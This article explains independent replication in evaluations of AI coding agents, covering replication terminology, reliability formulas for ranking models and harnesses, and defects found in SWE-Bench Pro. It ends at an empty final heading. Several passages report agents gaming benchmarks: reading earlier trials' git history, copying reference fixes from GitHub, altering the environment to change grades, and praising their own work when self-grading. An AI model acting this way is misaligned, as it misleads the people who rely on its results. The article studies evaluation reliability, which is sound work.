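# Independent replication in evaluations of AI coding agents

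## What is tested, and what it means to repeat a test

Independent replication means repeating a test in a way that could expose an error in the original. It matters for AI coding agents because several teams now test the same agents with different software, and readers often take agreement between the scores as confirmation. A coding agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. Teams usually measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way to check the results. Two evaluations can come from different companies and run on different machines, yet use the same benchmark's tasks and checks. If the checks are faulty, both scores are wrong in the same direction, so their agreement doesn't reveal the fault.

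### One trial from start to finish

SWE-bench Verified is a convenient example because its design is simple. It has 500 human-validated tasks, each built on an issue (a bug report or a request) from a popular Python project on the code-hosting site GitHub. Newer benchmarks now exist, and Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a paper from the software company Tessl, that OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. But the later benchmarks use the same basic set-up.

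Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a trial as one attempt at a task. If the issue reports that a date parser rejects 29 February, a trial runs roughly as follows.

1. The evaluation harness, the software that runs the whole test, loads the issue and the project's code as it stood before the developers fixed the bug.
2. It starts a container, an isolated set of files and processes on a host machine, and puts the code inside. The container, the machine, the limits on memory and processor time, and the network access together form the execution environment.
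3. It starts the agent harness, the program that gives the model its prompts, tools and working loop. Claude Code, Codex CLI and mini-swe-agent are agent harnesses.
4. The agent harness sends the issue and its own instructions to the model. The model returns text, which may include a request to run a command, such as a search for the parser's source file. The agent harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. This loop can go round many times.
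5. When the agent stops, the evaluation harness collects the patch, the difference between the old code and the new.
6. The evaluation harness applies the patch and runs tests that the agent has not seen. Tests in the FAIL_TO_PASS set failed before the developers' fix and must now pass. Tests in the PASS_TO_PASS set already passed and must go on passing. The trial succeeds only if both conditions hold.

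The grader is whatever decides whether a trial succeeds or fails. Here it is the hidden tests; elsewhere it may be a language model with a scoring guide, or a person. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of the trial, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the trial ends. SWE-bench Verified grades the code, whether or not the agent says at the end of its transcript that leap days now work.

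Grading can also be wrong. The hidden tests in SWE-bench come from the developers' own change, so they can depend on that change's function names and structure. Gorinova and colleagues object that a patch that fixes the bug in a different way may therefore fail. Anthropic reports a case from another benchmark, CORE-Bench, where its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher found that the grader penalised "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive agent harness, the same model scored 95%. Since the grading and the harness both changed, the increase cannot be attributed to either alone.

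The word "harness" can mean either the evaluation harness, which administers the test, or the agent harness, which is part of what is tested. (Some writers call the agent harness a scaffold, and Gorinova and colleagues add a "system harness" for the outer software that hands tasks to several agents.) A team that "used a different harness" may have built new testing software around the same agent or tested a different agent. "Runtime" is also ambiguous. Gorinova and colleagues use it for part of the environment in which the agent works, but in looser speech it can also mean the agent harness, the program that runs the agent's loop. A runtime-only repeat changes the execution environment or the agent harness and keeps the tasks, grader and model the same, so anyone who reports one has to specify which of the two changed.

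### From verdicts to a score

The pass rate is the share of trials that succeed. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 60% to 63% is 3 percentage points, or 5% in relative terms. The standard error is how far a measured pass rate typically falls, by chance, from the long-run rate, which is the rate that endless trials would give. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the long-run rate in 95% of repetitions.

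For *n* independent trials with pass rate *p*, the standard error is approximately

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

An agent that succeeds in 300 of 500 trials, one per task, has a pass rate of 60%, with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 64%. If two teams each drew their own 500 tasks from the same large pool and tested the same agent, their scores would differ by chance, but by no more than about 6 points 95% of the time. Scores from repeated runs on one fixed set of tasks tend to be closer together, because the mix of easy and hard tasks doesn't change.

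These calculations don't account for a faulty grader. If the hidden tests reject good patches on one task in twenty, running more trials narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct the score, which will be too low.

Teams also report success over several attempts. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt independently has a 75% chance of success, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%. Two teams with the same results for an agent can therefore publish very different figures if they use different measures.

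### What counts as a repeat

Scientific bodies do not agree on the terms for checking a result. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same input data, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data, and generalizability as the extent to which a result applies in other contexts or populations.

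For coding agents, it is unclear what counts as the data. If the data are the stored patches, grading them again is a reproduction, and the verdicts should match almost exactly. Any fresh run of the agent then counts towards replication because it produces new patches, even if the same team starts it an hour later on the same machine. A team can therefore defensibly say that it "replicated" a score without changing anything. If the data are the tasks, a fresh run is only an attempt at reproduction, and its results will seldom match exactly because model outputs vary.

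The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have checked, looks instead at who did the work and with what materials. In ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, repeatability means that a team repeats its own measurement with its own set-up. Under the current terms, a different team *reproduces* a result with the authors' artifacts (their code, data and scripts), and *replicates* it with artifacts it developed completely independently. ACM swapped the meanings of these last two words in 2020 to match other fields, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), so a badge from before mid-May of that year may carry the opposite meaning.

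Under the ACM's definitions, a second team that downloads SWE-bench Verified and runs its tests is reproducing the evaluation. To replicate it, the team would have to write new tasks, tests and testing software, which hardly any repeat of a public benchmark does. In both cases, the ACM allows the numbers to differ, as long as they agree within a tolerance suited to the experiment and the differences don't change the main claims.

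The ACM's terms are hard to apply to studies of commercial models. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 software engineering studies that used OpenAI models and supplied research artifacts. Only five were fit to run. None of those reproduced fully, and two seemed to reproduce in part. Because models had changed and the published materials were often incomplete, the researchers concluded that their own work was neither reproduction nor replication in the ACM's sense. They used the two words interchangeably. Their results show that the same set-up can easily become unavailable, but the sample is small and gives little evidence of how often agent scores fail to hold up.

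A cheaper kind of check uses the agent's saved output without running the agent again. *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, by Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, summarises a framework by the economists Dreber and Johannesson that divides reproduction into running the original code again, rebuilding the analysis from the written description, and trying other reasonable analyses of the same data. For a coding evaluation, this could mean regrading the saved patches with the original script, with a newly written one, or under another scoring rule. Regrading may reveal an error in the original script.

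*What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020) defines a replication as a study for which any outcome would be diagnostic evidence about an earlier claim, and rejects definitions based on procedure. A consistent result must raise confidence in the claim, and an inconsistent one must lower it. Take the claim that agent A fixes more Python bugs than agent B. A repeat on fresh Python bugs qualifies if its author would accept a loss by A as evidence against the claim. A repeat on Rust code probably does not, because if A lost, its defenders could fairly answer that the claim was about Python. Nosek and Errington call that a test of generalizability. They want researchers to commit beforehand, where possible, to counting either outcome as evidence, since people who already know the result find it easy to dismiss a failure as "not really a replication".

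Sometimes a replication does fail because its conditions differed from the original's. Otto Loewi's experiment on frogs suggested that nerves signal chemically, but later attempts to repeat it failed until researchers realised that they had used summer frogs and Loewi had used winter ones. An unrecorded memory limit could likewise make a replication of a coding evaluation fail.

Nosek and Errington's definition is the most useful of these for planning a repeat, because applying it requires deciding what would count as failure. However, it does not determine which errors the repeat can find. A second run with the same faulty tests may well be a replication in their sense, since it could contradict the original if the original score was a fluke, but it has almost no chance of revealing that the tests are faulty.

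For that it helps to list what changed. Gómez, Juristo and Vegas, in *Understanding replication of experiments in software engineering*, sort replications by four things that can vary. Carried over to coding agents, their scheme looks like this:

| What changes | In a coding-agent evaluation | What the change can check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on purpose | Fresh trials, everything else as before | Whether chance produced the result |
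| Protocol | Individual tasks, hidden tests, evaluation harness, statistical analysis | Whether the result comes from the materials or instruments |
| Operationalization (how an abstract cause or effect is put into practice) | Agent harness settings, execution environment, choice of pass@k or pass^k | How far the result depends on one way of running the agent or measuring success |
| Population | Other models, other programming languages, larger projects | Where the result holds |
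| Experimenters | A different team | Whether the people influenced the result |

A *literal* replication changes nothing deliberately, an *operational* one changes one or more of the four elements, and a *conceptual* one keeps only the hypothesis. Gómez and colleagues regard conceptual replication as the more powerful confirmation but also the riskiest, because when the results differ nobody can tell which change was responsible. They advise starting with small changes. They also note that a defective measuring instrument can affect every replication that uses it, and that using a different but equivalent instrument can reveal the defect. This supports one side of a long dispute over whether replicators should share materials at all.

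A literal replication of an agent evaluation is a rerun. A repeat that changes only the runtime mostly changes the operationalization and keeps the same measuring instrument. A repeat is an independent replication of a claim if its possible errors about that claim come from different sources than the original's. Independence therefore depends on the claim being checked. A claim about one particular model can only be checked with that model, so reusing the model is not a defect, but reusing a doubtful set of hidden tests may be.

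### Three meanings of "independent"

People who call an evaluation independent may be talking about its trials, its sources of error or its staff.

Trials are independent when the result of one does not change the chances of success in the others. Anthropic observed Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the git history (the log of code changes) from earlier trials. Failures can also be linked, such as when several trials share limited memory and it runs out.

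An independent replication does not share sources of error with the original evaluation. Independence can also mean that the evaluator has no stake in the result. A developer that tests its own product lacks this second kind of independence, and so does an agent that grades itself, since Anthropic reports that agents tend to praise their own work. Some replicators also avoid contact with the original team. Angermeir and colleagues avoided it because help might have introduced bias, though it might also have recovered some of the missing materials.

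Each kind of independence can occur without the others. Imagine that a university laboratory reports a 60% pass rate for a company's agent, with a fresh container for every trial, and that three repeats follow:

- The company runs the laboratory's tasks and tests again, also with a fresh container each time. Only the trials are independent.
- The company writes new tasks, new tests and a new evaluation harness, but runs every trial in one container, where the agent can read what it left behind earlier. Only the sources of error are separate from the laboratory's.
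- A charity with no interest in the outcome runs the laboratory's tasks and tests, again in a single container with leftover files. Only the evaluator is independent.

Suppose the laboratory's tests wrongly accept some broken patches, which inflates the score. The scores from the company's rerun and the charity's repeat would be inflated too. Only the company's new evaluation could reveal the problem, even though the company has a stake in the result and its trials are contaminated.

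## Deciding which claim the replication should test

A component shared by two evaluations is a problem only if it could make the claim being tested wrong. So nobody can judge whether a replication is independent until someone has written down that claim.

Suppose one team runs a model in Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified and reports a pass rate of 60%. A second team runs the same model in mini-swe-agent, with the same tasks and hidden tests, and gets 61%. If the claim is that this model in Claude Code passes 60% of the benchmark, the second team has tested a different coding agent. If the second team had scored 45%, the first could fairly have replied that the result didn't apply to its agent, so by Nosek and Errington's definition the second run doesn't replicate that claim. If the claim is that the choice between the two harnesses hardly matters, the two runs together are the original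 experiment, and nobody has repeated it yet. If the claim is that the model fixes about 60% of ordinary Python bugs, both scores depend on the same 500 tasks and would agree even if those tasks were unusually easy.

Whether a replication should keep the original grader also depends on the claim. In the earlier example, hidden tests reject good patches on one task in twenty. If the claim is about how many tasks the agent passes under the benchmark's own rules, the replication has to use those tests because they are part of the definition of passing. If the claim is about how many bugs the agent fixes, the tests are a source of error, and the replication ought to replace them. If the claim is that model A beats model B, the tests may do no harm, since they lower both scores, unless B's patches tend to follow the developers' naming more closely than A's and so pass more often.

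### What each claim requires

| Claim | A replication must keep | It must vary | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| This coding agent has this pass rate on this benchmark | Model version, agent harness and settings, tasks, hidden tests, resource limits, scoring measure | The trials, which must be fresh; also the team, machines and evaluation harness, where a set-up mistake could hide | A pass rate further from the original than chance allows |
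| One model ranks above another whatever the agent harness | The models and their settings, with the same harnesses and tasks for each | The agent harnesses, preferably several that the original did not use; the tasks too, if the claim reaches beyond them | The order changes with the harness |
| Changing from agent harness X to Y raises the pass rate | Both harnesses; within each comparison, the same model, tasks, grader and execution environment | The trials; the models and tasks too, if the claim covers more than the original ones | The difference disappears or reverses |
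| The coding agent is good at coding work beyond the benchmark | The coding agent and the kind of work that the claim names | The tasks, which must come from a different source, and with them the tests or other grader | Clearly worse results on the new work |

The third column follows a rule that the philosopher Machery proposes in *What Is a Replication?* (2022). Researchers treat some components of an experiment as random, meaning as samples from a larger group, and a replication draws new samples of those components. In *Discussion* (2021), Fletcher, Jones and Rothman respond to the 2020 version of the paper. They object that the rule is too restrictive about what people may generalize from a replication, and that it misunderstands how random sampling relates to generalizing. The objection has some force for coding agents, because teams pick agent harnesses they can install rather than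 drawing them at random. A result that holds in three very different harnesses is still informative, but researchers need to know how harnesses differ to justify extending it to a fourth.

The first and last claims in the table are often stated with the same number, but their margins of error differ. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, calls performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance across the wider population of similar questions *generalized accuracy*. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 250 tasks and a 25% chance of passing each of another 250 has an expected pass rate of 60%. With one trial per task, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points if the claim concerns only those 500 tasks. If the claim concerns a larger pool that these tasks represent, the standard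 error is the 2.2 points given earlier.

NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A replication on the same tasks could therefore confirm a gap between two models that a replication on new tasks would not. NIST's data come from 22 language models on three question benchmarks, none of which tests coding agents.

### Splitting the variation by source

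Generalizability theory is a way to calculate how much each of these choices matters. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced it in 1963. A pupil's mark for an essay, for example, depends on the pupil, the question and the marker. In the theory's terms, the pupil is the object of measurement, and questions and markers are facets. An analyst splits the variance of the marks (their average squared distance from the mean) into parts for pupils, for each facet and for each interaction, such as one marker's liking for one pupil's style. With coding agents, the object of measurement might be the model, and the facets might be tasks and agent harnesses. A model-by-harness interaction means that some models gain more than others from a particular harness.

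A generalizability study first estimates the variances from data. A decision study then uses them to predict how reliable another design would be, such as one with more tasks or harnesses. Brennan (2025), in *Generalizability Theory*, introduces both stages with a hypothetical writing test and recommends the method for designing efficient measurements and finding sources of error.

The investigators first have to say how far they want to generalize. According to *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research*, a facet is random if they want to generalize beyond the conditions they tried and fixed if they don't need to, and the reliability coefficient depends on that choice. The agent harness is fixed for a company that will only use Claude Code. If the claim is about models under any harness, the harness is random, and any difference between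 harnesses that changes the models' ranking counts as error.

### A formula for ranking models

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to 22 benchmarks for AI agents, not all of them about coding. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, where every model attempts the same tasks in the same harnesses, their reliability coefficient is

Eρ² = σ²(M) / [ σ²(M) + σ²(IM)/*n*ᵢ + σ²(MA)/*n*ₐ + σ²(IMA,e)/(*n*ᵢ*n*ₐ) ]

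- σ²(M) is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses. It is the signal, and everything else in the denominator is error.
- σ²(IM) is the model-by-task variance: some models do better on some tasks (I stands for item).
- σ²(MA) is the model-by-harness variance (A stands for agent scaffold, their term for the harness).
- σ²(IMA,e) is the residual. It combines chance with effects peculiar to one model on one task in one harness.
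- *n*ᵢ is the number of tasks and *n*ₐ the number of agent harnesses.

Eρ² runs from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the models' measured scores and the scores they would average over the whole population of tasks and harnesses. The variances are on a log-odds scale, on which a 50% chance of passing is 0, a 73% chance is 1 and an 88% chance is 2. The usual statistical model for pass-or-fail results fixes the residual variance on this scale at π²/3, or about 3.29, by convention rather than estimating it from the data.

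The formula omits the average difference between harnesses and the difficulty of the tasks because effects that are the same for every model don't change the models' ranking.

This example uses a model variance of 1, a model-by-harness variance of 0.5, a model-by-task variance of 1 and the standard residual of 3.29. With one harness and 100 tasks, the error is 1/100 + 0.5/1 + 3.29/100, or 0.543. Reliability is therefore 1/1.543, about 0.65. Other designs compare as follows.

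| Agent harnesses | Tasks | Trials per model | Error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.543 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 0.514 | 0.66 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.500 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 33 | 99 | 0.230 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.188 | 0.84 |

Adding tasks shrinks only the terms that contain *n*ᵢ. With a single harness, the model-by-harness variance stays at 0.5 no matter how many tasks the team adds, so reliability cannot exceed 0.67. Running 33 tasks on each of three harnesses takes slightly fewer trials than running 100 tasks on one harness and gives a much more reliable ranking.

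Ranking complete coding agents, each a fixed pair of model and harness, is an easier problem. Hardy and colleagues then count the harness variance σ²(A) and the model-by-harness variance as signal:

Eρ² = [ σ²(M) + σ²(A) + σ²(MA) ] / [ σ²(M) + σ²(A) + σ²(MA) + ( σ²(IM) + σ²(IA) + σ²(IMA,e) )/*n*ᵢ ]

Here σ²(IA) is the task-by-harness variance. If σ²(A) is 0.5, σ²(IA) is 1, and the other values stay as before, the signal is 2 and the error over 100 tasks is 0.053, so the reliability for ranking agents is 0.97. The reliability for ranking models from the same trials is 0.65.

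### Estimates from agent leaderboards

The main estimates use nine of the 22 benchmarks, all from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which a group at Princeton University runs. These nine supply 29,923 trials of 54 models in 13 agent harnesses. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking fixed pairs of model and harness, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking models. The other 13 benchmarks served as a cross-check and belong to the Harbor Index, a small collection of tasks taken from many benchmarks.

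Five of the nine involve writing or running code, and Hardy and colleagues give these estimates for them:

| Benchmark | Models | Model–harness pairs | Reliability, ranking pairs | Reliability, ranking models | The same with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published results) | 34 | 56 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 17 | 37 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
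| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 19 | 25 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (50 GitHub issues) | 24 | 26 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 13 | 14 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |

Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097 on any of the nine benchmarks. The largest gain would be on a customer-service benchmark, while SWE-bench Verified Mini would gain only 0.009. So a second team that writes hundreds of new GitHub issues and runs them in the original harness would add little evidence about models in general, but its work would be valuable for testing a claim about how well the one agent it runs handles new issues.

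Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two harnesses agree on the order of the models when both use the same tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. These figures are nearly the same as the range for ranking models, but they should not count as a second finding, because with a single harness the two formulas have the same denominator. Their numerators differ only by σ²(IM)/*n*ᵢ, which is small when there are many tasks.

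The study offers less support for the claim that one harness is better than another. Its analysis gives an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the harness than with the model, so a new harness can change which tasks an agent solves without changing the overall score much. But Hardy and colleagues say that their data don't support causal claims about replacing one harness with another, which require a controlled comparison where only the harness changes.

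Testing the claim about wider ability requires more benchmarks. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Rankings on single benchmarks can disagree badly even within coding. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings, and is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between SWE-bench Verified Mini and SciCode it is 0.12, and between SWE-bench Verified Mini and USACO it is 0.03. Some of that disagreement may come from the different harnesses and the small number of models. The pooled figure of 0.75 includes web browsing and airline bookings, so it applies to agent work in general. Someone testing a claim about coding would have to pool coding benchmarks.

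A claim about a model's score is even harder to support than one about its rank. Easy tasks or a favorable harness can raise every model's score, so differences in task difficulty and average differences between harnesses count as error when calculating the reliability of scores, though not of ranks. On several of the nine benchmarks, reliability for scores stayed near zero. Hardy and colleagues conclude that these data can't support a reliable absolute score for any model separate from its harness.

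### How far to trust the estimates

The weakest part of the evidence is the small number of harnesses. Each of the nine benchmarks has two or three, and 11 of the 13 harnesses appear on only one benchmark. Only two of the 24 models on SWE-bench Verified Mini ran in both of its harnesses, and only one model did on USACO. The estimates of model-by-harness variance for these two benchmarks therefore depend heavily on the assumptions of the statistical model.

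The uncertainty intervals are wide as a result. The estimated agreement between harnesses on Online-Mind2Web is 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Estimates also depend on the method: across the five that Hardy and colleagues tried, the share of variation on SWE-bench Verified Mini attributed to the harness ranges from 7% to 65%, partly because some methods use the log-odds scale and others the raw results. If models respond differently to harnesses, the formulas imply that a ranking of agents is more secure than a ranking of models, but the size of the gap on any one coding benchmark is much less certain.

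The formula also treats harnesses as random draws from a population. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others*, a medical application of the theory, counts a facet as random if any other set of conditions of the same size could have replaced the ones in the study. The leaderboard's harnesses hardly meet this criterion. Most benchmarks pair one general-purpose harness with one built for that benchmark, and developers often design a harness and a benchmark together. Two such harnesses may differ more than two ordinary commercial ones would, or in ways that don't matter to most users.

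Reliability also depends on the models being compared. If they are close in ability, σ²(M) is small and the coefficient falls, even if the benchmark is unchanged, so an estimate from one generation of models may not hold for the next. A ranking with a high coefficient can still be wrong, for example if the hidden tests favour one model's style of patch in every harness.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a similar analysis of safety benchmarks, shows how little a small design can establish. It used five models, four agent harnesses and four benchmarks. The confidence interval for reliability ran from 0.000 to 0.879, so the data could not show whether the ranking was worthless or very good. Adding harnesses alone would not have solved the problem, because about 59% of the random variation came from different models doing well on different benchmarks. Even with eight harnesses and 12 benchmarks,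 the projected reliability was only 0.51.

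## Listing what the evaluations share

Once the claim is written down, the next step is to compare the two evaluations part by part and list anything they share that could make both wrong about it. Each list covers only one pair, because a third evaluation may share its tasks with one of them and its grader with the other.

A component counts as *same* if both evaluations use an identical item, *separate* if each team made its own without working from the other's, and *derived* if it is an altered copy, or one of two altered copies with a common origin. The list should include what changed in each derived component, because an edit usually removes only the faults its author was looking for. If nobody knows where a component came from, it should count as *same* until someone finds out.

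The next step is to write down, for every component that isn't separate, an error it could cause in both evaluations. When hidden tests determine the verdict, the grader row below covers the scripts that run the tests and read their output.

| Component | Error it could cause in both evaluations |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The model saw the fixes in training, or the tasks are easier than the work the claim covers |
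| Instructions | They omit something the tests require, or give the answer away |
| Hidden tests | They reject correct patches or accept broken ones |
| Container images | A missing library makes correct patches fail, or leftover files reveal the fix |
| Model endpoint (the address where the provider serves the model) | The provider changes the model or its settings without notice |
| Agent harness | A bug or a short time limit stops the agent early |
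| Grader | A script misreads the test output |
| Analysis code | It drops crashed trials or miscalculates the pass rate |
| People and their interests | They share a misunderstanding, or a reason not to question a welcome result |

Cross out any error that could not affect the claim. The rest show which components a replication should replace.

Reusing a component can also create an error that the original evaluation didn't have. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes a case from τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated user by making changes to a database. τ-bench's grading function runs the reference solution on the database to work out what it should contain, and leaves the result there. This is harmless in τ-bench's own software, which doesn't look at the database again. Chen's evaluation harness scored each trial later, so it read the reference solution's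 data instead of the agent's and recorded a success rate of 94.3%. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database, the rate was 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's score by between 24 and 34 points and changed which agent came first. The list should therefore record how each evaluation uses a shared component as well as where the component came from.

### What shared tasks can hide

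SWE-Bench Pro shows how much can be wrong with tasks that many teams share. The company Scale AI built it as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public tasks from 11 code repositories. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, engineers took pairs of consecutive versions of a project in which the later version made a failing test pass, and built a container for each. People then wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements. The tests therefore came from the developers' own change, while someone else wrote the instructions afterwards and could easily leave out a detail that the tests depended on.

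Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed all 731 tasks. They repaired 391 and removed 89, for a total of 480 (66%). They count each task once, under its main defect.

| Defect | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't mention | 119 | 22 | Correct patches fail |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct patches fail |
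| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 | The task is too easy |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 | Incomplete patches can pass |
| Grading set-up or container decides the result | 228 | 19 | Correct patches fail |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 | No confirmed defect |

This does not mean that 66% of the old grades were wrong. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to grading files, often to stop a script from running a project's whole test suite when only a few tests counted. The four rows about instructions and tests add up to 212 tasks, or 29%. OpenAI's July 2026 audit, which Dan and colleagues cite, similarly estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. This is only weak confirmation, because the two figures may not count the same defects.

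In one of the repaired tasks, from a security scanner called vuls, the agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. Under the instructions, if an application's name was unreadable, the agent was to use the name of its folder. Agents therefore reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". None of the agents that Dan and colleagues tried on the old version passed. When they added the missing rule to the instructions, all five systems they tested passed. In another task, the tests checked only how a new cache handled errors, so a function that always returned "false" could pass.

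If ten teams had each written an evaluation harness around these two tasks, all ten harnesses would have failed the good patch and passed the useless one. Using more harnesses would have averaged out chance differences, but they would all have applied the same wrong rule, and their close agreement would have made the scores look more trustworthy. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 tasks whose instructions they had repaired. Before the repair, every agent they tried had failed 18 of them, which would have looked like evidence that the tasks were hard.

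A new evaluation harness could have exposed some of the other defects. On 47 tasks, a script that read test results assigned some tests to the wrong file and lost some failures. On other tasks, a testing tool started as many as 128 parallel processes for a small file and crashed. Copying the original grading scripts would have reproduced these faults, but a team that wrote its own might have got different results and investigated why.

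Midway through the repairs, Dan and colleagues also found that a leading model had used the network connection to copy reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 make up almost 16% of the benchmark. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since an agent can fail a task it passed the day before. But chance should turn failures into passes about as often as the reverse, and in a similar check by another team, 186 of a model's passes became failures while only 15 failures became passes. Agents also sometimes altered their environment in ways that affected the grade without solving the task, so V2 applies each patch to a fresh container and grades it there.

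To find the defects, Dan and colleagues had a language model compare each task's instructions with its tests and reference patch. They also ran agents on every task and had a model judge whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. This second check found 39 suspect tasks that the comparison had missed. Engineers then reviewed every suspected defect and rejected those in 45 of the 200 suspect tasks. Before a repaired instruction from this round went into the release, a second engineer who had not seen the original task had to write a solution that passed the hidden tests, using only the new text.

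That is a good check for missing requirements, but it can't show that the tests reject bad patches. The same is true of the paper's finding that at least one leading system solves each of the remaining 642 tasks, since an agent can pass a weak test as easily as a good one.

### A completed list

The other team's check uses SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separately repaired version of the same benchmark. Suppose one laboratory runs GPT-5.6 in Codex CLI on V2, another runs the same agent on SWE-Bench Pro Verified, and both report scores of about 95%. Both laboratories claim that the agent can resolve about 95% of real issues in projects like those in the benchmarks. The benchmark details below come from Dan and colleagues, and the rest of the example is invented.

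| Component | Mark | Reason | Error that could remain in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Derived | Both benchmarks start from the same 731 tasks | The model remembers the published fixes |
| Instructions | Derived | Each team edited those it found faulty | A gap that both teams missed |
| Hidden tests | Derived | V2 removed tasks with bad tests but hardly changed the tests it kept | Tests that accept incomplete patches |
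| Container images | Derived | V2 altered the original images; assume the other team did too | A missing library |
| Model endpoint | Same | Both laboratories use OpenAI's service | An unannounced change to the model |
| Agent harness | Same | Both use the same version of Codex CLI | None, since the claim is about this agent |
| Grader | Derived | V2 hardened the original scripts; assume the other team also started from them | A misreading that neither team found |
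| Analysis code | Separate | Each laboratory wrote its own | None expected |
| People and interests | Separate | The laboratories have no connection to each other or to OpenAI | None expected |

The laboratories are separate, but they use the same tasks and mostly the same tests, so their agreement adds little support for a claim about real issues in general. Their agreement would be stronger evidence that neither laboratory had made a mistake in running the agent or calculating the score.

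The same two benchmarks better support a different claim, that access to published fixes had inflated scores on the original. The V2 team cut off all network access except to the model, while the other team blocked a list of websites. Different people ran the two checks, and both found that many successes disappeared. Both checks rely on the original tasks, which is appropriate because the claim is about those tasks. Each team was promoting its own repaired version and so had some reason to emphasise faults in the original, but emphasis alone would not easily account for the number of lost passes.

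Replacing the tasks is the most direct way to find out whether a model did well because it had seen them. When Scale launched SWE-Bench Pro, it also tested models on 276 private tasks from 18 codebases belonging to start-ups. Two older models scored lower on the private tasks than on the public ones. GPT-5 fell from 23.1% to 14.9%, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 17.8%. GPT-5's drop is larger than chance would explain. The public tasks may have leaked into its training data, or the private tasks may have been harder. The two models also swapped ranks, but a gap of 2.9 points on 276 tasks is well within chance. Scale made both sets, so any flaw in how it writes tasks could affect both.

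### The dispute over sharing materials

Software engineering researchers have argued for years about whether a replicator should use the original team's materials. They were mostly thinking of experiments on programmers, but evaluations of AI coding agents have the same problem.

In 2008, Shull, Carver and colleagues divided replications into exact ones, which follow the original procedure as closely as possible, and conceptual ones, which ask the same question in a different way. Exact replications are dependent if they keep all conditions the same or very similar, and independent if they deliberately change one or more major aspects. Under this definition, a coding evaluation might count as independent even if it reused every hidden test. According to Gómez and colleagues, Shull's group recommends reusing some materials so that the two experiments are similar enough to compare. In *Replication's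 Role in Software Engineering*, Brooks, Roper and colleagues (2008) conclude that the field's only way forward is to publish packages of experimental materials for others to use.

*The role of replications in empirical software engineering* (Kitchenham, 2008) gave "a word of warning" in the same journal issue as Shull's article. Gómez and colleagues list Kitchenham among the researchers who advise replicators to use different procedures and materials, because reusing the original ones makes the studies dependent and can carry an error from one to the next.

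Shared materials are better for finding flukes. Juristo and Gómez (2012), in *Replication of Software Engineering Experiments*, point out that identical repeats in effect enlarge the sample, and most software engineering experiments need larger samples. They calculate that if an experiment has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a false result by accident, two identical experiments have a 1 in 400 chance of both doing so. This calculation applies only to chance errors, not to errors from a faulty test.

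Gómez and colleagues quote Collins's observation about physics that when little is known about an area, a very similar experiment can provide strong confirmation, because any small change might affect the result in ways nobody understands. As knowledge grows, similar experiments confirm less. For a new coding benchmark, it makes sense to check first that another team can get roughly the same score with the original materials. SWE-Bench Pro is past that stage. Its main faults were in the tasks, tests and grading scripts, and another run with the same materials would have repeated them.

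### Separate work can still fail together

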